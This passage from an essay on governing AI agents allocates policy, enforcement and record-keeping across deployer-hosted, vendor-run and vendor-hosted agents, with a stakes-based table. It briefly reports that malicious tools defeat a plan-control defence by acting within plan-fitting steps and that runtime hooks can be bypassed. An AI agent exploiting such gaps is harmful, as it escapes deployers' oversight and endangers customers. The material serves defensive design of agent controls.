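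Controlling the plan doesn't necessarily control what each step does. Drift is less strict than these platforms because it allows the plan to change. In Joos and Pradel's tests, it preserved most of the agent's usefulness, but most attacks still succeeded because a malicious tool could do its damage during a step that fitted the plan.

Deployers who use these platforms also still depend on a vendor. A platform that writes the plan, evaluates it and releases each step has more control than a runtime with a hook. The deployer would have to apply the same ownership test to the platform.

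### An allocation

In the table below, "low stakes" means the deployer can easily undo a mistake, as with an edit to a draft. "High stakes" means a mistake is hard to reverse or hurts other people, as with a payment, a production release or a leak of customer records.

| Deployment | Stakes | Policy | Decision | Enforcement | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer hosts the runtime | Low | Team that runs the agent | That team's code | The runtime | That team |
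| Deployer hosts the runtime | High | Deployer, within legal minimums | Deployer's security team | The resource and network, with the runtime as an early check | Resource owner, with checkpoints sent to an outside witness |
| Vendor's program on the deployer's machines | Low | Deployer, starting from the vendor's defaults | Vendor's built-in checks | Vendor's program | Vendor's program, with logs sent to the deployer |
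| Vendor's program on the deployer's machines | High | Deployer, within legal minimums | Deployer's policy service, or an independent company's | The resource, network and operating system, with the hook as an early check | Deployer's own systems, compared with the vendor's log |
| Vendor hosts the agent | Low | Deployer, within the vendor's options | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, with logs sent to the deployer |
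| Vendor hosts the agent | High | Deployer, within legal minimums | Deployer for its own resources, vendor for actions inside its service | The resource, and the vendor inside its service | Resource owner and vendor, with an outside witness for the vendor's log |

The deployer sets the policy in every row because it knows which recipients, releases and payments are legitimate. When the stakes are high, the law should set a minimum, because the policy can harm customers and others outside the company who had no part in writing it.

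When the deployer hosts a low-stakes agent, one team can reasonably handle all of the enforcement. That team's code has the full context, and a second layer of checks could cost more than the mistakes it prevents. At high stakes, the team that built the agent may be too keen to keep it running, so a separate security team should make the enforcement decisions. The resource and the network should carry out those decisions because the runtime's checks miss several paths. An outside witness makes it harder for the deployer to rewrite the record later, which matters to a regulator with no records of its own.

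When a vendor's agent does low-stakes work, the vendor's built-in checks are a reasonable choice. Anthropic's experiment suggests that these checks catch more than a tired employee would, and the deployer avoids most of the upkeep. The deployer can use logs sent by the vendor to spot repeated errors and tighten the settings. For high-stakes work, a policy service that the vendor can't change should decide which actions to allow. If the deployer uses several vendors, an independent company could run that service. The resource an agent is trying to use can reject a bad request even if the hook in the vendor's runtime fails, while network and operating-system controls cover actions that never reach one of the deployer's resources. The deployer's own records can show what the vendor's log left out.

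A hosted agent leaves the deployer with the fewest options. For low-stakes work, the deployer can let the vendor decide, enforce and keep the main record if the agent gets no sensitive data or powerful credentials. For high-stakes work, the deployer should issue short-lived credentials and have its own database, mail server or deployment server allow or refuse each request. Only the vendor can control actions inside its own service, so the contract should make it liable for skipped checks and require a witnessed log. If the vendor won't agree to these terms, the deployer should not give the agent access to the customer table.
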